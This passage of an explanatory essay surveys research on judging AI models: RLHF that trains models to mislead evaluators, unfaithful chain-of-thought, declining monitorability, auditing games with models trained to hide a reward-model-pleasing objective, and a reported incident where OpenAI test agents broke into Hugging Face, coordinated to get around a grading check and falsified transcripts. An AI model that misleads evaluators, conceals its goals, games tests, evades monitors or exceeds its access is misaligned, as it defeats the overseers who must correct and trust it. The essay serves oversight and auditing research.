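| General preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

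The trained story models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation, and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on running tests, and many faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. A developer who debugs by looking at a few outputs could be misled in the same way as an evaluator.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. It cut stories off after 482 tokens, though the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories. Training could therefore reward arguments for sounding right, with no good way to check whether they were correct.

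They repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they made the missing information unavailable again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They had enough computing power to test only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations.

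The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but it weakens the paper's claim to have used an ordinary training procedure. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing, but not how often normal RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

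All the models people judged in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. More accurate models may make readers less overconfident on average, because more of the readers' confidence is justified. But the remaining errors could be just as hard to spot. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader who believes everything it says will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its mistakes.

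### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Since readers judge explanations so poorly, it would help to know whether the explanations are true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case where researchers could compare a model's explanation of its own answer with its internals. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the activity that led to the answer, 95.

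The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out the last digit exactly. Suppose the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and the estimate of their sum is 92. Since 6 and 9 add up to 15, the answer must end in 5, and the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works as long as the estimate is less than five away from the right answer.

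When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found. Their explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, Claude's account is better evidence of how people describe addition than of how Claude adds.

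The answer 95 fits both methods, and a wrong answer might too. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A system that combines an estimate of 89 with a last digit of 5 also gets 85, because 85 is the closest number to 89 that ends in 5. A user who saw this error could easily take it as confirmation that Claude was carrying digits.

Other language models may use different methods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers on circles, much as the small networks trained on modular addition do.

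Claude's explanations of its own reasoning are sometimes accurate. When researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, they found internal activity that corresponded to a step in its written reasoning, computing the square root of 64. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that led to it.

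Anthropic acknowledges that the method behind these findings captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that its tools may introduce artefacts. Evidence that a step occurred is stronger than evidence that it didn't, because a step that seems to be missing might be in the part the method doesn't capture. Understanding the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours, so nobody can check every self-explanation this way.

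### Testing written reasoning with hints

There is a cheaper test that needs only black-box access. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. They call it *faithful* if its steps correspond to the process that actually produced the answer. An experimenter can test this as follows:

1. She asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B.
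2. She asks it again with a hint, such as "I think the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, she checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the model often switches to the hinted answer and rarely mentions the hint, its stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. The prompt with the hint is a conflict input, because a model that ignored the hint should still answer B.

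The experimenter also needs to know how often the answer would have changed without the hint. Suppose it changes to C in 30% of cases when she adds the hint, and in 5% when she only repeats the question. Then about a sixth of the switches may have nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases it would be wrong to call an explanation unfaithful for not mentioning it.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models could use their written reasoning to justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, seem to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison found three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models. However, that comparison used only one collection of questions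 and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

Reasoning models' explanations are better but still not reliable, as Anthropic reported in its 2025 study of planted hints, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without such hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer and when asked whether the second is. If it argues sensibly each time, at least one argument can't be the real reason for its answer. The paper found reasoning models generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

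What a reader learns also depends on which text she sees. Reasoning models usually produce a long draft and then a shorter answer, and some services show users only the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, Xiong and colleagues found that the draft may be more faithful than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same kind of divergence between draft and answer in models with public weights.

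A hint test can reveal that an explanation is false or incomplete, but an explanation that passes can still be false. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. A model could mention every hint and still wrongly explain how it adds 36 and 59.

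### When written reasoning is useful

Claude's description of carrying the 1 came after the answer, so the description played no part in producing it. Reasoning that comes before an answer can affect it, because the model takes its own text as input when it produces the next word. That text is part of the mechanism if changing it changes the answer.

An experimenter can check whether a model uses the steps it writes by editing them. Suppose a model, asked for 347 × 26, writes that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 6 is 2,082, which makes 9,022. The experimenter changes 2,082 to 2,182 and lets the model continue from there. If the total becomes 9,122, the model used the written number. If it stays at 9,022, the model either corrected the error or got the total in some other way.

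Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether Claude models rely on their written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes and rephrasing it. The models sometimes still reached the right answer, but this doesn't mean that they never use written reasoning. *Lie to Me* concludes from the research that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

The task affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each word. It can add two small numbers within that limit without writing anything down. For a long calculation or a complicated plan, it may have to write intermediate results and use them later. The text is then much more likely to reveal something important, even if it leaves out a good deal. In a 2025 article, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR similarly argued that a chain of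 thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

For safety, a developer may not need a full account of the mechanism. She may only want to know whether the model is planning to cheat on a test. Researchers call reasoning *monitorable* if a person or program reading it can detect such behaviour. Reasoning that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

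Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". It also reports that OpenAI says monitoring has helped it reduce misaligned behaviour in its models.

OpenAI's own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, which it released to selected customers in September 2026, suggest that the word "fragile" was justified. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, they found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

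OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal. It acknowledges that models like Astra could evade its monitors, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit the view that written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

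A change in design could weaken that link between hard tasks and written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

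## Audits that compare outputs, training data and internal access

A developer who distrusts a model's account of itself can examine its training data or its weights as well as its outputs. To find out how much each helps, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check the auditors' conclusions.

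### A model that pleases its grader

In the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective concerned the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. The team invented 52 flaws in this scoring. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

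The model learned about these flaws from 522,670 computer-written documents, including paper abstracts and company memos, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered them. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, but gave it no examples of exploiting the other five and no reward for doing so.

The model also came to exploit those five flaws. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the behaviours they favour in 17% of possible cases before any of this training and in 45% afterwards. For the 47 trained flaws, the rate rose from 23% to 37%.

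This suggests that the model had learned a general tendency to do what reward models like, rather than 47 separate habits. To test this further, the team gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw, such as a fondness for code blocks, and then asked it about a different article. The model sometimes put a needless code block in its answer. It followed the reported preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, mathematicians, which 47 separate habits wouldn't explain.

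Marks and colleagues therefore say that the model has an *objective* of pleasing reward models, meaning only that it behaves consistently with that aim in many settings, including some that were not in its training. Because this is a claim about behaviour, the right outputs can support it without explaining the internal computation.

At first the model also revealed the objective. When asked about its odd style of Python code, it mentioned reward models in 23% of its answers. The team therefore trained it to conceal the objective. On new prompts designed to expose the objective, the share of answers that discussed the flaws fell from 39% to 3%.

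### Four teams of human auditors

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. They had about a day to look for anything worrying and up to two more days to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem. To succeed, they had to conclude that the habit came from the model exploiting flaws in reward models, and identify more than 90% of those flaws.

Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data. The sample contained 4.5 million sequences of general text and about 80,000 examples from later stages of training. The fourth team, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts and read outputs.

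| Team | Members | Access | Time until the key discovery | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Weights and data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | Weights and data | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | Outputs only | Not found after 14 hours | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called *features*, from a very long list. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most.

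One member of Team 1 solved the problem alone. He gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that became active. He went through almost 200 of them before finding one that responded to the documents about reward-model flaws.

Team 2 began by listing the model's oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. When they put a list of these oddities into a prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model flaws.

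Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, and in practice never looked at the weights. They started the model's answers with words that read like a private note, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it succeeded by searching for a character's name that the computer-written documents happened to reuse.

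Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to say what others want to hear. But they identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. They couldn't rule out, for example, that the developers had trained the model to show each behaviour directly. The training data would have been evidence against this, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

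The model's outputs could have revealed the answer. The model would have described the flaws in detail to anyone who asked about the Oxford study on reward models, but Team 4 had no reason to ask. By contrast, no number of trials at one delay can tell the twin networks apart.

### What made the difference

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, says that access to the training data "proved crucial". The best evidence is the contrast between Teams 3 and 4, which both studied the model only through its outputs. Team 3 could also search the training data and succeeded, while Team 4 failed after using about seven times as much working time. The comparison is imperfect because the teams also had different members, and Anthropic employees may have known better what to look for.

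The game provides much less evidence about the value of access to the weights. No team had the weights without the training data, and all three successful teams reached the answer by finding the documents in that data.

The teams also needed a clue before they could search the training data, and they got it from the model's outputs or activations. Only one sequence in 10,000 came from the documents about reward models, so someone who read 1,000 random sequences would have had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

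Team 1's speed is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it looks, because Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. When one member found the documents within 90 minutes, the organisers put him and everyone who had seen his solution in Team 1, and the rest in Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest among ten people with the same tools. In an earlier trial with a prototype of the model, a researcher with the same access searched for nine hours and found nothing.

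An ordinary text search could also have replaced the sparse autoencoder in Team 1's case. Marks and colleagues later used a small, separate model to rank the training texts by how close they were in meaning to the same sentence about concerning behaviors, and one of the key documents came 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success is poor evidence that the features had exposed something hidden in the model.

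Features helped in cases where the search failed. An auditor who searches the data for a recipe that oddly contains chocolate finds more recipes. But while the model processes such a recipe, features for reward-model flaws are active alongside those for cooking. According to Anthropic's summary, switching these features on and off shows that they cause the model to include the chocolate. The paper is more cautious and reports that, for some flaws, strengthening the relevant feature made the behaviour less likely, which the team couldn't explain. The researchers also knew the answer when they ran these tests, so an auditor who didn't know it might not have thought to run them.

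The game may have been harder than a real audit because the team had deliberately trained the model to conceal its objective, which a developer wouldn't normally do. But it may also have been easier, because the training data contained explicit descriptions of the flaws. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's objective may not be written down anywhere in its training data. Keyword searches would then be of little use, and features might be harder to find and interpret. Because only four teams took part, the researchers don't claim to have measured how well one method works compared with another.

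### Repeating the experiment on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. An AI interrogator based on Claude, rather than human teams, audited the model by generating ways to make it reveal its objective and holding conversations with it.

The interrogator often succeeded before the model learned concealment but almost never afterwards, even when the researchers told the interrogator what the secret was. This concealment was stronger than in the original study. There, Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal information about the flaws in 1.2% of conversations by having it write the user's side as well as its own, and in 11.4% of attempts by having it continue a plain text about "the assistant". Both methods almost always failed on the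 new model.

The replication team then examined features from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama. One feature was active when the model exploited many of the flaws, for instance when it quoted a country's population for no reason or urged the user to vote. It also responded to the documents about the Oxford study. The model therefore seems to have linked these habits internally to what it had read about reward models.

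An auditor might still have missed the link. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so it would hardly look suspicious. The researchers knew which habits to compare it with, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

### An AI auditor with different tools

Human auditing games are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The agent had no access to training data, so the experiment compares outputs with internals more directly than the human game did.

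The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constantly flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They combined each method with a weaker and a stronger form of concealment training, which produced 56 models.

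The agent could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
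| Have the model write the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Use one of these three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Alter the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access in the broad sense used in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński et al., 2025), which covers any method where the auditor supplies text and reads the model's continuation. This includes having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An outside auditor with only a chat window therefore has less access than the winning agent did.

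Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. When the concealment training was stronger, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training were the hardest to audit, and on these no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

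The results were poor partly because the agent often failed to use good evidence. One model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also wasted time following up false leads, because the alteration meant to increase honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have.

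The set-up may also have favoured the black-box tools. The agent could give the helper a hint, and the helper then wrote varied prompts. Most of the internal tools used activations from the same 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour such as praising only Anthropic's researchers. The results are therefore better evidence about these tools as this agent used them than about how much information the internals contain. A stronger or human auditor might rank the tools differently.

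Sheshadri and colleagues also describe comparisons in which black-box access was less effective. In a 2025 auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, human auditors with black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. However, it needed the earlier version of the model, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

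### Finding the faulty twin

An auditor who has a sound model for comparison may still miss the fault. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) split into a group that planted faults and a group of human auditors who looked for them.

In the first round, the auditors received pairs of small image classifiers. One network in each pair was sound, and the other had learned to label pictures with a red triangle in the top-left corner as trucks, which it did about 90% of the time. On ordinary pictures, their accuracy differed by only 0.4% on average, so a normal test score wouldn't have shown which was faulty.

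The auditors tried several methods of picking out the faulty network, and guessing would have been right half the time:

- **Adding random noise to the pictures** and comparing how much each network's performance fell was right 58% of the time.
- **Comparing internal representations** was right for 9 pairs out of 15. Guessing would do at least this well about 30% of the time.
- **Comparing feature attributions** was right for 11 pairs out of 15, which guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time.
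- **Changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss**, then comparing the networks' losses, was right 82% of the time. When a hint led the auditors to look only at trucks, it was right every time.

The last method requires internal access because it uses the network's weights to work out how to change each pixel. It was clearly the best, but even when it identified the faulty network, it didn't reveal the red triangle. Identifying the faulty network may be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but an engineer would also need to know what was wrong with it to decide which training images to remove.

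The same thing happened with a language model that had learned to claim cures for incurable diseases. The auditors could tell at once which of two models had been modified, because it contained the extra weights that LoRA adds, but they couldn't tell from this that the change involved medicine. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, they noticed that the modified model's stories were more likely to end happily, but they still didn't work out the full behaviour.

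Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that audits of language models need some hint about the fault, but in one of their own rounds the auditors succeeded without one. The faulty model had secret instructions in its system prompt, and the auditors recovered all of them from its outputs. Those instructions were text that the model could repeat, much like the Oxford study in the human auditing game. A tendency that training has spread across the weights may not exist as text that auditors can recover.

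### What drove OpenAI's agents

In a real investigation, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

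Their evidence was mostly text the agents had produced: about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 had used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The report concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than by the more obvious motive of stealing the answers to the agents' tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already found a shortcut to the required answers, so stealing them would have gained little. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached improperly. In the two days before the attack, most activity on the board was about ways around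 this check.

As far as the investigators could tell, the check didn't exist. Someone who saw only the break-in would have been unlikely to guess that a mistaken belief about grading was behind it. Access to the agents' reasoning and messages made that explanation possible.

This reasoning is also better evidence than Claude's after-the-fact account of how it adds. The agents wrote down their plans before acting on them and used one another's messages to divide up the work, so the messages helped cause the behaviour the investigators wanted to explain. The agents also discussed cheating openly, which makes it less likely that the messages were a cover for some other purpose.

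The main weakness is that the investigators couldn't read everything themselves. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

Credulity is a more ordinary error that may matter more here. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An AI analyst that accepts the agents' stated reasons too easily is especially likely to misjudge their motives.

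Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale, and some communications were missing. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period around the attack and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The conclusion about the scorer is a fairly reliable account of what most of the agents were working towards, because their plans, their messages and the order of events all support it. It is less certain for any single agent, because agents joined at different times and often did tasks that others had assigned.

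The transcripts show what the agents did and the reasons they gave at the time, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents willing to go this far. To find that out, investigators would also have to examine how OpenAI trained them, which was outside the scope of this inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.
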